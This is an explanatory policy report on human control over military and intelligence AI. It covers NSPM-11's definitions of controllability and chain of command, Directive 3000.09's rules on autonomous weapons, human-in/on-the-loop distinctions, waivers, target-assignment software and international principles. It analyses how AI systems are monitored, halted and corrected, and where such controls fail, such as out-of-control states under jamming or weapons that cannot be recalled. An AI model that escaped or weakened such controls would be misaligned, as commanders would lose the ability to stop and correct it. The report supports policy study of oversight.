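# Chain of command and human control over AI in military and intelligence use

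## What do "chain of command" and "controllability" mean for military AI?

President Donald Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (NSPM-11), a directive on artificial intelligence, on 5 June 2026. It applies to the US military, the intelligence agencies and other federal bodies that build or run national security systems. Most of it is meant to get agencies to buy the newest commercial AI and put it to use faster. It also requires AI for national security to be "controllable" and directs the Pentagon to revise its weapons rules so that the AI it adopts will "respect the chain of command", the line of people through whom orders pass from the President down to the soldier. Both phrases need clear definitions before anyone can check a real system against them.

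The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) sets out a policy with four pillars. Under "adoption", agencies look for missions where AI would help and remove barriers to using it. Under "adaptation", they take commercial or open-source systems from many suppliers and fit them to the task, developing systems in-house where security or the mission rules out a commercial product. Under "assurance", agencies must ensure that the AI they adopt is "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable" and operates within law and policy, and suppliers may not disable a system that the government depends on. "Accountability" forbids using AI to censor speech, embed ideological bias or carry out unlawful surveillance, and makes commanders and agency heads answerable for keeping to those limits.

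NSPM-11 replaced NSM-25, the memorandum on the same subject that President Joe Biden issued in 2024. Commentators disagree about how much changed. The trade publication Breaking Defense called the new memorandum a sweeping revision of Biden-era guardrails, and the privacy group EPIC, in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), says it pays only lip service to constitutional rights. Nguyen and Horowitz, in *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, are less alarmed by the text. Horowitz, a former Pentagon official who worked on emerging capabilities, finds more continuity than change in it, and mainly doubts whether this administration will carry it out. He has a good case for continuity at least in the vocabulary of control, since most of it has earlier precedents.

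The memorandum ends with a list of definitions. Reliability is a system's ability to perform as required, without failure, under given conditions. Robustness is its ability to maintain a level of performance in varied circumstances, including ones it was not designed for. Steerability is the ability to shape a system's internal behaviour so that it pursues given objectives. Controllability is the capacity to "monitor the operation and outcomes of a system and take corrective action as needed".

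The same list defines a chain of command as a "properly designated succession of individuals" through whom authority, direction and control pass "to accomplish a lawful objective". The 2021 edition of the Department of Defense's dictionary of military terms defined it more narrowly, as a "succession of commanding officers from a superior to a subordinate". The newer definition needs the broader word "individuals" because NSPM-11 also covers civilian agencies such as the CIA. It also adds "lawful", which raises the problem of unlawful orders. More important for AI, every link in the chain is a person under both definitions. Software may carry an order or break a general order down into tasks for particular units, but neither definition gives it any authority of its own.

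### Controllability, term by term

A system's operation is what it does while it runs, including the data it takes in, the object it tracks and the step it is about to take. Its outcomes are its effects in the world, such as which building a missile hit or whose name an analyst put on a list. A targeting program may run without a fault and still recommend a house whose occupants moved out last week. Its logs would look normal, and the mistake would be visible only in the outcome. A program can also reach the right answer by a faulty method, which would be visible only in its operation. Because the definition covers both operation and outcomes, checking that the system is running normally would not be enough to meet it.

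Monitoring implies that someone watches the system in time to act. Logs that nobody reads until an inquiry begins can help assign blame and fix faults, but they do not help the mission under way. Corrective action covers any step that changes, limits, pauses, reverses or ends what a system is doing, from narrowing a drone's search area to shutting the system down. "As needed" means that someone has to judge when action is needed, which requires some idea of what the system should be doing.

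Control requires both monitoring and acting, so failures in either reduce it, even when each seems reliable by itself. If operators notice nine in ten errors and successfully correct nine in ten of those, they fix about 81 of every 100 errors and the other 19 get through.

The definition of controllability doesn't specify who must be able to monitor and correct the system. An engineer at the company that made the software could meet it by monitoring the system remotely and sending out a patch. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the memorandum comes closer to linking controllability to the chain of command, since it mentions controllable systems and clear accountability under that chain in the same sentence. The sensible reading is that the person who can monitor and correct the system should be in the chain of command or answer promptly to it. However, that is an inference, and an agency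 that preferred a looser arrangement could interpret the text to allow one.

There is no time limit for halting a system either. An officer who can halt a supply-ordering program within an hour has it well under control, but an hour is useless for an interceptor that flies for twenty seconds. Nor is there a standard for how often the controls must work. A tester could easily produce a reliability figure by measuring how well a drone finds tanks, without ever measuring how well it obeys a recall order under jamming. This is possible even though reliability arguably covers the controls too, since a stop command is part of the system and the system must "perform as required".

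Intervening can also be dangerous. Switching off a ship's automatic defences because they have begun to behave oddly is corrective action, but in the middle of a missile attack it may lead to the loss of the ship. A commander will sometimes be right to leave a faulty system running. The definition doesn't cover how to weigh the fault against the mission, and perhaps no definition could, but a requirement that ignores the risks of stopping a system will look easier to meet than it is.

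Nguyen, formerly the chief responsible AI officer at the National Security Agency, reads much of this into the text. He says the standard requires a system that people test before deployment, monitor while it runs and can disconnect "the moment it goes wrong". The memorandum itself contains no requirement as strict as that.

A weapon can be steerable without being controllable. One example is a "fire and forget" missile with no data link. It is steerable because the crew chooses the target before launch and the guidance software pursues only that target. Once it launches, the crew can no longer control it, even if they see a school bus drive into the target area.

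An army unit might buy a sealed program that marks possible missile launchers in satellite pictures. The unit cannot retrain or instruct it, and nobody there knows why it keeps marking grain silos. But every mark appears on an analyst's screen next to the picture, the analyst can reject any of them, and the unit can turn the program off and go back to searching by eye. As long as the analyst really checks the marks, the program is controllable but not steerable for the unit. The company that built the program could steer it, so whether a program is steerable also depends on who is trying to steer it.

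### Two older definitions

The Pentagon adopted a similar requirement in February 2020 as one of five ethical principles for AI. The fifth principle in the Department of Defense's *DOD Adopts Ethical Principles for Artificial Intelligence* is that AI should be "governable". The department will design its systems to detect and avoid unintended effects, with a means to "disengage or deactivate" any deployed system that shows unintended behaviour. In PBS's *Pentagon adopts new ethical principles for using AI in war*, Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, who then ran the Pentagon's joint AI centre, summarised this as the need for a way to disengage or deactivate the system.

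Unlike controllability, the 2020 principle sets a minimum requirement that people be able to shut the system down. "Corrective action" is broader, since it includes gentler and more precise measures than shutdown, but an agency might claim to have met it by adjusting a setting the following week. The 2020 wording is also narrower because its shutdown clause applies only to unintended behaviour. "Outcomes" in NSPM-11 covers cases where a system behaves as its designers intended but still does harm because the situation has changed.

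The Defense Innovation Board, the advisory panel that proposed the principles in 2019, called in its draft for "human or automated disengagement or deactivation". According to Brookings' *Assessing ethical AI principles in defense*, the board accepted that scale, time and cost make it impossible to keep humans in the loop all the time, so it wanted systems that could shut themselves down when they began to go off course. The department left out the words "human or automated" when it adopted the principle. Officials can therefore argue either way about whether an automated shutdown satisfies it, and NSPM-11 does not settle the question.

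In April 2024 two international standards bodies, ISO and IEC, published a more detailed technical specification, *Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems* (2024). It uses "control" in the engineering sense, in which a controller monitors a system's output, compares it with the expected output, and takes corrective action when the two do not match. NSPM-11 includes the monitoring and the corrective action but not the comparison. This matters because an operator cannot tell an error from an unexpected success unless someone has written down beforehand what the system should produce. In military use the expected output would come from the order, the rules of engagement, and the commander's limits on area and time, and somebody has to translate those into terms that a person at a screen can check.

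ISO/IEC then give two conditions for controllability. The system must be able to represent its state to a controller well enough for the controller to control it, and it must be able to accept and execute the controller's instructions, so that its state changes. A system that can no longer receive or carry out feasible instructions is in what they call an "out of control state". They list causes including interrupted communications, defects, lack of resources and security problems. In war, an enemy will try to cause what would be accidents in a civilian system. On a literal reading, the missile without a data link is also out of control from launch, even if it flies accurately.

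The specification also defines terms for matters that NSPM-11 does not address. "Cost of control" is the time, energy and other resources that an intervention uses, together with its side effects. "Transfer of control" is the handover from one controller to another, or from the machine to a person, and the specification warns that either side may be unsure of the state of things during the handover. It treats a controllable AI system as two connected systems, one that does the AI work and one that makes control possible, which is a good reason to test the second as thoroughly as the first.

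ISO/IEC, however, deliberately take no position on who controls the system. Their controller is an "authorized human or another external agent", and the agent may be another program. NSPM-11 fills this gap by defining the chain of command as a set of individuals. Together, the two documents describe the mechanism of control and the people who exercise it, but neither gives a figure for speed or dependability. The closest either comes is the specification's wording that a handover should take place within "reasonable" limits. The President gave defence and intelligence officials 120 days to submit standard methods for testing AI, and because the memorandum creates no rights enforceable in court, an agency's own reading of "controllable" will often be decisive.

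### The American chain of command

The President, whom the Constitution makes commander in chief, is at the top of the American chain of command. The Secretary of Defense, who has also used the title Secretary of War since September 2025, is next. Below the secretary, the chain divides into two branches, which the U.S. Institute of Peace's *Guide for Participants in Peace, Stability, and Relief Operations* describes as operational and administrative. An AI system usually has to pass from one branch to the other.

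The operational branch, which does the fighting, runs from the President to the secretary and then to the commander of a combatant command, unless the President directs otherwise, under the U.S. Code's *Combatant commands* section, 10 U.S.C. 162. A combatant command is a headquarters with a broad, continuing mission and forces from several services. Central Command, which covers the Middle East, was one of 11 in September 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*. The President appoints a four-star officer to lead each command, subject to Senate confirmation.

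The Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, whom many people take to be the head of the armed forces, is not in this chain of command. The President may send orders through the chairman, and the secretary may ask the chairman to oversee the commands, but under the next part of the law, the U.S. Code's *Role of Chairman of Joint Chiefs of Staff*, this oversight confers no command authority. This is a helpful precedent for software that relays orders or turns them into tasks, because American law already separates transmitting a command from the power to give one.

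Under section 164, a combatant commander can direct and organise forces, assign tasks, set the chain of command beneath him or her, and suspend an officer from duty. Both halves of controllability are therefore in place for human subordinates, since the commander receives their reports and can give them orders or dismiss them. The same section requires a commander who considers his or her authority, direction or control over assigned forces insufficient to tell the secretary promptly. Congress wrote that requirement in 1986 with disputes between headquarters in mind, but a commander whose units depend on software that nobody in the command can stop or alter might reasonably think it applies.

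The administrative branch prepares forces for that commander. It runs from the President and the secretary to the civilian secretaries of the Army, Navy and Air Force, whose departments recruit, train and equip those forces. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) on command and control of the military traces this arrangement to the Goldwater-Nichols Act of 1986. Congress passed the act after the failed attempt to rescue hostages in Iran in 1980 and the Marine deployment to Beirut in 1983. Some observers blamed problems in those operations on confusion over whether the services or the combatant commanders were ultimately in charge.

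AI could bring some of that confusion back. A service typically buys and tests a system, trains its operators and maintains its software, and a combatant commander then uses it. If a target-recognition program starts mistaking tractors for rocket launchers, the commander can order units to stop using it within the hour. But the service and its contractors are responsible for retraining the model, because that counts as maintenance. The service and the commander are in different branches of the chain of command, and the lowest official with authority over both is the Secretary of Defense.

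The Pentagon may soon redraw this line. On 30 September 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to build and provide autonomous and robotic systems for the whole military. In October the National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* described it as still a concept, with a path towards it due by 1 October 2027. The President could create the command alone, though the budget and buying powers that Hegseth described may need legislation. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reported on 2 December that an internal memo had since set near-term deadlines for the work. A headquarters with its own buying powers could get faults in the field repaired sooner. It could also leave regional commanders relying on yet another headquarters for changes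 to the machines they command.

Authority over an individual system is also divided among several people. A commander at some level decides to use the system on a particular mission. An operator runs it; the 2023 directive on autonomous weapons defines that role as "a person who operates a platform or weapon system", as Human Rights Watch (2023) noted. The authorising official, a less familiar role, formally assumes responsibility for running an information system at an acceptable level of risk, according to NIST's *authorizing official* entry. Most new autonomous weapons also need approval from senior Pentagon officials before formal development and again before fielding, under the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023).

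An authorising official judges the risk in general and in advance, often far from any fighting. The commander weighs it for one operation and learns the outcome mostly from reports. The operator watches the system run but may never find out what it hit. Each of them may have only part of the ability in NSPM-11's definition.

### Three kinds of use, and the loop

The requirements for control also depend on what the AI does. Decision-support systems gather information, rank it or recommend something, and leave the formal decision to a person. A typical one scans aerial imagery for possible targets. The simplest correction is for the person to say no, which is easy if they have the time and knowledge to do it.

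An AI agent plans and carries out a series of actions toward a goal, using software tools or machines. An agent told to keep a brigade supplied with fuel might read the stock records, work out where supplies will run short, place orders and rebook trucks, with each step building on the one before. A supervisor who checks only at the end of the day sees the outcome but not the steps that led to it. Some of those steps cannot be reversed, since a cancelled order, for example, may have lost its place in the queue.

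Under the Pentagon's definition, a weapon system is autonomous if, after someone switches it on, it can choose its own targets and attack them with no more input from an operator. The definition also covers weapons that an operator supervises, as DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023) reported. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, considers it a critical gap that no one can agree on what the term means. The Pentagon's definition depends on what the operator does, not on how advanced the machine is, so an old automatic gun that defends a ship can count as autonomous while a far more advanced program that recommends targets does not.

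In practice, these kinds of system can be combined. A decision-support program may rank targets, an agent may match each one to a drone, and the drone may make the final approach by itself. An officer who approves the ranking then approves the start of a process whose later stages can fail in their own ways.

The usual shorthand for a person's place in such a process is the "loop". A system with a human in the loop may not act until a person approves, while one with a human on the loop acts unless a person stops it. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) on lethal autonomous weapons applies these terms to the Pentagon's categories. Semi-autonomous weapons, which engage only targets that an operator has selected, have a human in the loop. Supervised autonomous weapons, whose engagements an operator can monitor and halt, have a human on the loop. Weapons that select and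 engage targets without either form of human control are "out of the loop".

American policy does not require a human in the loop. The Pentagon's standard is "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and the Congressional Research Service (2026) explains that a person can meet it by assessing the surroundings and deciding to deploy a weapon that then operates by itself. NSPM-11 does not require a human in the loop either. Its definition of controllability is closest to a human on the loop, but it applies to every kind of AI system and includes corrections that do not halt the system.

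Human approval of a target does not always come with the ability to intervene later. The Congressional Research Service counts fire-and-forget missiles among the weapons with a human in the loop because a person picked the target, even though there may be no way to correct the missile once it is in the air. Nobody approves each shot of an automatic ship-defence gun, but a sailor who can see what it is tracking and stop it in time has the ability that NSPM-11 describes.

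## Which rules already require human authority over military AI?

The main American rule is Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons. Deputy Secretary of Defense Ashton Carter issued it in November 2012, and Kathleen Hicks, a later deputy secretary, approved a revised version on 25 January 2023. The department said that technology, its own structure and the security environment had changed but that the core of the policy had not, according to ASDNews' *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (2023). The directive applies to the whole department, including the combatant commanders. Because it is not a statute, the Pentagon can rewrite it without a vote in Congress.

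NSPM-11 gave the secretary 90 days, until 3 September 2026, to update the directive and required a review every year after that. The Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version by early December. An internal memo of 30 November on the planned Autonomous Warfare Command gives no sign of one either. The milestones Vincent reports from it cover career fields for robotics specialists, talks with Congress about the command's powers, and the choice of a commander by 7 January 2027. A new version could exist unpublished. The secretary must by law describe and explain any change to the defence committees within 30 days, as the Congressional Research Service notes, but the public might not be told. For now, the 2023 text is the best available guide to what the Pentagon requires.

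### What Directive 3000.09 requires of a weapon

The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) requires the department to design autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment". A separate clause on conduct requires anyone who authorises, directs or carries out the use of such a weapon to do so with appropriate care and in accordance with the law of war, treaties, safety rules and the rules of engagement. A weapon could therefore meet the design requirement and still be used by an officer who approves everything on the screen, in which case only the conduct clause would apply.

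The directive does not define "appropriate". In a 2018 white paper quoted by the Congressional Research Service, the US government called the word flexible and said the right level of human judgment can differ between weapons, kinds of warfare and even functions within a single weapon. American diplomats at the United Nations had made a similar point in 2016 and, Tan reports, described the standard as deliberately vague. The vagueness has a good reason, since an interceptor over open sea and a drone above a market town need very different amounts of human attention. But an official would struggle to reject a weapon on the wording alone.

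The clause closest to NSPM-11's "corrective action" requires a weapon to complete its engagements within a time, an area and other limits that match what its commander and operator intended. If it cannot, it must end the engagement or get more input from the operator before continuing. For example, a drone ordered to search one valley for twenty minutes should break off when the time runs out or get operator input before continuing.

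This safeguard is useful, but it depends on the weapon detecting that it has reached a limit. A clock is enough to check the time limit, and a position fix is enough to check the area unless the enemy is jamming satellite navigation. A limit such as "only while the road is empty of civilians" is much harder for a machine to check. The clause also lets the weapon either stop or request human input, so a weapon without a radio link can comply by stopping. The clause therefore holds the weapon to the commander's intentions but doesn't guarantee that the commander can change them after launch.

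Under the directive, only "operator-supervised" autonomous weapons must have that stronger ability. Their design must let operators step in and terminate engagements, including after a malfunction, "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". This is the closest the directive comes to a speed requirement, and it is sensible because it ties the time allowed to the damage at stake rather than to a fixed number of seconds. But it appears only in the glossary, in the definition of that one class of weapon, so other autonomous weapons can be approved without it.

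The rules on operator interfaces are more specific. An interface must be easy for trained operators to understand and make clear which actions they perform and which the system performs. It must also give "transparent feedback on system status" and clear procedures for turning functions on and off. Relevant personnel must be able to audit and explain the technology and its data sources. In NSPM-11's terms, these rules cover a system's operation better than its outcomes, since no clause on interfaces requires the screen to show what a drone hit.

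Much of the directive concerns testing. Weapons must go through realistic trials against opponents who adapt and take countermeasures, and testers must look for unanticipated behaviour. The directive defines failure broadly to include any loss of intended function, whether from coding errors, human mistakes, faulty interaction between people and machines, jamming, decoys or degraded communications. A recall order that never reaches a drone because of jamming should therefore count as a failure, whereas NSPM-11's definition of reliability leaves this open. Under the directive, minimising failure means reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" while still meeting the mission's objectives. The people who want the weapon also judge what is acceptable.

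After the first round of operational tests, any change to the system must be appropriately tested to make sure it has not weakened critical safety features. Before fielding, officials must also confirm that tests have shown engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly enough for "timely correction" of unintended behaviour. The operator may be able to stop one drone in one attack, but only the service and its contractors can correct the software in all the drones. The directive does not specify how many hours or days that may take.

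For weapons that use AI, the directive adds the 2020 ethical principles and a plan called the Responsible AI Strategy and Implementation Pathway. Officials have to certify that a weapon is consistent with the plan, which other offices have not finished carrying out. Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026) reports that the Government Accountability Office, Congress's watchdog, found 29 of the plan's 64 efforts incomplete in April 2026, and that the office responsible had filled three of its ten posts by February. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that the GAO also surveyed officials on ten AI projects, and four of them said their project's requirements were not aligned with the department's responsible AI tenets. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, noted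 that the tenets come from a memo and not from a department instruction. Ten projects out of more than 300 are too few to show how common the problem is, and some were at an early stage.

### Senior review, exemptions and waivers

Most new autonomous weapons need senior review before formal development and again before fielding. At the first stage, the under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering must agree, together with the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. At the second, the under secretary for acquisition replaces the one for research and engineering. Before development, the reviewers check whether the design would allow enough human judgment, whether the weapon will stop or request human input when it reaches its limits, and whether it accounts for risks to people and things that are not targets. Before fielding, they look for evidence that the interface, training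 and controls work. A weapon must go through the review again if its algorithms, missions, surroundings or targets change substantially.

None of these reviewers commands forces in the field, so their authority covers the weapon but not any particular strike. The directive connects their decision to the chain of command by requiring combatant commanders to use each weapon consistently with its design, testing, operator training and approval. Commanders also may not use an exempt weapon outside its exemption without senior review. For example, if a unit's drones attack only targets that an operator has picked, the commander cannot let them start picking their own without that review, even if the software has a setting for it.

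The exemptions from senior review are fairly wide. They cover semi-autonomous weapons. They also cover operator-supervised weapons that defend bases, crewed ships and vehicles, or deployed drones, provided these weapons target only equipment, such as incoming missiles, and not people. Autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-physical force against equipment are exempt too, which would include some electronic jammers. Exempt weapons must still meet the rules on human judgment, interfaces and testing, and the under secretary for acquisition must make sure someone documents why each exemption applies.

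A drone may fit the definitions of both an autonomous and a semi-autonomous weapon. An autonomous weapon is one that "can" select and engage targets by itself, while a semi-autonomous weapon "is intended to" engage only targets an operator has selected. Tan gives the example of the Altius, a drone made by the American company Anduril. It can find and track targets and could plausibly count as autonomous, but according to a 2023 interview with the company's chief executive, an operator still had to decide whether it attacked. The drone needs senior review if the Pentagon goes by what it can do, but may not if the Pentagon goes by its intended use. The exemption refers to how the makers or users intend each mode to function, which supports the second reading. Whether a drone needs review may therefore depend largely on a setting that a software update could change.

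In cases of "urgent military need", any of the four reviewing officials may also ask the Deputy Secretary of Defense to waive the senior review. As worded, the waiver covers only the review. The requirements for human judgment, testing and a legal assessment are in other parts of the directive and still apply, but under a waiver the senior officials no longer have to check that a service has met them.

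Congress added a reporting duty in the defence act for fiscal year 2026. *Notification of waivers under Department of Defense Directive 3000.09* requires the secretary to notify the congressional defence committees in writing within 30 days of any waiver. The notice must give the reasons, describe the weapon or technology, and estimate how long the waiver will last. It must be unclassified but may have a classified annex. The duty also covers waivers under any successor to Directive 3000.09, so it will still apply after the directive is updated.

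Congress must be told of a waiver but cannot veto it. A unit could use a weapon for four weeks before any member of Congress heard of the waiver, and the law sets no limit on how long a waiver may run. There would also be fewer waivers to report if the updated directive dropped senior review or exempted many more weapons from it. Congress would learn of that change through the separate duty to explain changes to the directive. It also receives an annual report on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons until the end of 2029.

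The directive does not require a human operator in the loop, and it sets out how to win approval for a weapon without one. But a Pentagon official claimed in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop when using autonomous capabilities". Tan knows of no reports that the United States has authorised the use of a fully autonomous offensive weapon, so the official may have been describing practice, which can change without an amendment to the directive.

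Some senators want firmer rules in statute. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) describes a draft defence act that the Senate Armed Services Committee finished on 10 June. The draft would write the existing review process into law and require weapons to allow operator supervision, include ways to intervene or terminate, fall back to manual control, supply adequate monitoring data and record how they selected targets. These requirements are much closer to a working definition of controllability than anything in NSPM-11. The draft would also set up a database of failures and near misses, and forbid using AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. Liang does not mention a minimum time for a human decision, such as the five seconds proposed in Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026).

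The Senate draft would rely heavily on the Pentagon's operational testing office, whose proposed budget the administration has cut by two-thirds. The House committee's version is less detailed and leaves more to the Pentagon. In mid-November Congress still had to negotiate and pass a final act, and The Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) called its future uncertain. Horowitz, who was responsible for the 2023 revision of the directive, told NOTUS that he was not especially worried about another update because he trusts the military to insist on reliable weapons. He would still like Congress to write into law the human role in decisions to use force.

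### Does software that assigns targets count as a weapon?

Directive 3000.09 does not apply to cyber capabilities, unarmed vehicles, mines, or autonomous systems "that are not weapon systems". The last exclusion matters most for AI. A program that ranks possible targets for a person to consider is ordinarily decision support, so the directive's rules on testing, interfaces and review do not apply to it. In June 2026 the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, Cameron Stanley, announced a network of AI agents that would give commanders faster access to better information. Such a network could influence many strikes without being a weapon under the directive.

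In *Defining Autonomy*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande argue that the update should bring orchestration software, which combines sensor data and assigns tasks or targets to many machines, inside the definition. They would define an autonomous weapon system as any "agent" that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention, whether it is built into a munition or is software that commands one.

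Bondar and Mande draw their evidence mainly from Ukraine, where drones carry out about 80 percent of strike missions on both sides. A single small attack drone can need three to six people, including a pilot, a sensor operator, an engineer and a commander. No army can staff hundreds of thousands of drones a month that way, so armies are moving the work of coordinating them into software. Ukraine's system, Delta, began in 2016 as a digital map made by volunteers. It now takes in drone video, satellite pictures, acoustic sensor data and reports from civilians. Bondar and Mande expect such programs to start selecting targets without an operator soon, and they point out that a definition covering only the drone would leave out the software where the decision is made.

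They want the United States to build such software faster and start experimenting with autonomy now, and they regard prolonged caution as dangerous while Russia is learning in combat. This makes their proposal on definitions more persuasive in one way, because they would accept more oversight of the technology they want to promote. They say little about how much the extra review would slow development.

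Tan would keep the definitions but make them more precise. The directive allows a semi-autonomous weapon to attack a "specific target group" that an operator has selected, such as a particular formation of tanks. Tan complains that the Pentagon has not made clear how narrow such a group must be. The glossary is clearer than Tan allows, because it explicitly excludes a general class of targets or a particular model of tank. Tan's best example is a harder case, in which a brigade launches a swarm of drones at a tank formation that scouts saw twenty minutes earlier, and the tanks have scattered by the time the drones arrive. It is unclear whether the drones may then hunt for them one by one. Tan also wants the update to explain where AI agents that plan and carry out military actions belong.

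To compare the two proposals, suppose a brigade has forty armed drones and a program that assigns targets to them. The program analyzes video of a valley, identifies vehicles and matches each one to a drone. Each drone then flies to its vehicle and attacks it.

In the simplest arrangement, an officer approves every match before the drone leaves. The current directive handles this well. It lets a semi-autonomous weapon find targets, rank them and decide when to fire, as long as an operator keeps control over the selection. The drones are therefore semi-autonomous and need no senior review. Tan's changes would not alter that. The CSIS definition might, because it depends on what the software can do. A program that could make the matches without approval would count as autonomous even if the brigade had locked that function.

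Now suppose the officer orders the program to destroy every rocket launcher in the valley before noon. No person has selected a particular launcher or group of launchers, since "every rocket launcher" is a class. Together, the program and the drones select and engage targets by themselves, so they ought to count as an autonomous weapon system. But a service that wanted to avoid senior review could treat them separately, arguing that each drone attacks only the target it receives and that the program is not a weapon because it carries no explosives.

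The argument is weak even under the existing text. The directive defines an operator as a person, so a target selected by the program was not selected by an operator. The directive also takes its definition of "weapon system" from the Pentagon's dictionary, whose 2021 edition defined it as one or more weapons together with the related equipment, services and personnel that make them self-sufficient. The drones have no targets without the program, so it fits that definition fairly easily. The main advantage of Bondar and Mande's proposal is that it would remove the doubt. Tan's firmer definition of a target group would confirm that an order to destroy a whole class is too broad, but it would not by itself settle whether the program is part of the weapon system.

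In the third case, the officer approves an attack on eight launchers parked together, but the launchers drive off in different directions while the drones are in the air. The program finds six launchers nearby, which may or may not be among the original eight, and reassigns the drones to them. Tan's approach is better here, because the problem is how far the officer's selection still applies once the facts have changed. Classifying the software as a weapon would send it to senior review, but the reviewers would still need a rule for when the program must ask the officer again. They could start from the clause that requires a weapon to stop or seek input when it cannot keep to the commander's intentions.

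The CSIS proposal would also be burdensome if officials interpreted it as broadly as possible. Bondar and Mande write that any agent in the military "whose actions can lead to a kill or to destruction" would come under the directive. That could include a program that summarises intelligence reports or one that decides which battery gets ammunition first. Orchestration software may change every few weeks, and each substantial change to its algorithms could require another round of approval from three of the Pentagon's busiest officials. Those officials would probably respond by approving updates in bulk or using waivers.

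A narrower rule would solve most of the problem by treating software that selects targets for a weapon as part of that weapon system whenever no person selects them first. The Pentagon could adopt it alongside Tan's clarification. Programs that only make recommendations would remain outside the directive. NSPM-11 already requires every AI system in national security to be controllable, but these programs lack a procedure like the directive's for checking that they are.

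### The Joint Staff's targeting manual

In April 2026 the Joint Staff revised Joint Publication 3-60, the military's joint targeting doctrine, without announcing the change. The doctrine sets out how American forces decide what to fire at. In June several accounts described the document as opening the way to fully autonomous weapons. Those accounts originate from a Bloomberg News report, which NDTV carried as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*.

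The new version is unclassified, but the Joint Staff has not released it, and the only public edition is from 2018. The quotations therefore rest on Bloomberg's reading of the new version. A Joint Staff spokesperson confirmed that the revision was significant and included a new chapter covering AI. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Quarterly Newsletter* (2026) announced that the service had revised its own targeting doctrine to incorporate changes from Joint Publication 3-60, including 50 revised definitions. The newsletter confirms that the joint manual changed, but its summary of the targeting changes does not mention autonomous weapons.

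The much-quoted passage, in the chapter on the future of targeting, describes a move from systems in which a human initiates actions to ones "where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", or from a human in the loop to a human on the loop. It also suggests that the speed of war and the progress of adversaries "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". This forecast does not give any unit permission to use such a weapon. Anyone wanting to build one would still need approval under Directive 3000.09 or a waiver.

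Other passages are more cautious. The manual warns against over-reliance on AI output without human oversight and calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines, though it doesn't supply them. It also makes commanders responsible for the priorities, effects and timing of strikes in their area, whatever automated tools they use. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. The official was describing the present and the chapter is about the future, so the two are compatible. Still, doctrine influences how officers train and what they ask industry to build, and planners who expect to need full autonomy are more likely to end up with it.

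### International law and other countries' rules

The strongest international rules are also the oldest, those of international humanitarian law (the law of armed conflict). Forces must distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate harm to civilians and take feasible precautions to protect them. These rules bind states whatever weapon they use. *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (News, 2026) explains that countries have yet to agree on specific prohibitions and restrictions for autonomous weapons. Existing law doesn't require a person to approve each shot, but it can limit autonomy indirectly, because a commander who cannot predict what a weapon will hit may be unable to comply with the law.

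Several newer texts refer directly to a human chain of command but are not legally binding. In 2019, the parties to the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers, endorsed eleven guiding principles on autonomous weapons. One is that states should ensure accountability, including by operating these weapons within a responsible chain of human command and control. Another is that humans must keep responsibility for decisions on the use of weapons, since no one can transfer accountability to a machine.

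The US State Department used nearly the same phrase in its Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, issued on 9 November 2023. By late November 2024, 58 states had endorsed it, according to the Congressional Research Service. The declaration covers military AI in general, so it applies to target-assignment software whether or not anyone calls that software a weapon. The safeguards it lists include the ability to detect unintended consequences and to disengage or deactivate a system. States that endorse it make a political commitment that courts cannot enforce, though an ally can complain if they break it.

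The word "responsible" goes beyond NSPM-11's definition of a chain of command, which requires only properly designated individuals. A chain can meet that definition even if nobody in it knows enough about the software to answer for it. However, neither the UN principles nor the declaration specifies who must be able to see or stop the system.

NATO adopted "governability" as one of its principles for AI in 2021. Its wording closely follows the Pentagon's 2020 principle, but it adds appropriate interaction between humans and machines and calls for the ability to "take steps, such as disengagement or deactivation" when a system shows unintended behaviour. Since shutdown is only an example, NATO's version allows smaller corrections, as NSPM-11 does. The principle guides the allies' own policies but is not a treaty obligation.

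Britain's standard is "appropriate human oversight", which The Cove, an Australian Army website, traces to JSP 936, a Ministry of Defence publication of November 2024. An earlier British policy, from 2022, ruled out weapons that identify, select and attack targets without "context-appropriate human involvement". Like Directive 3000.09, JSP 936 is an internal rule that the ministry can revise. "Oversight" arguably demands a little more than the American "judgment", because it suggests that someone is still watching after launch, while a commander can exercise judgment entirely beforehand. But "appropriate" qualifies both words, so the practical difference may be small, and British and American officers could probably approve the same drone under either standard.

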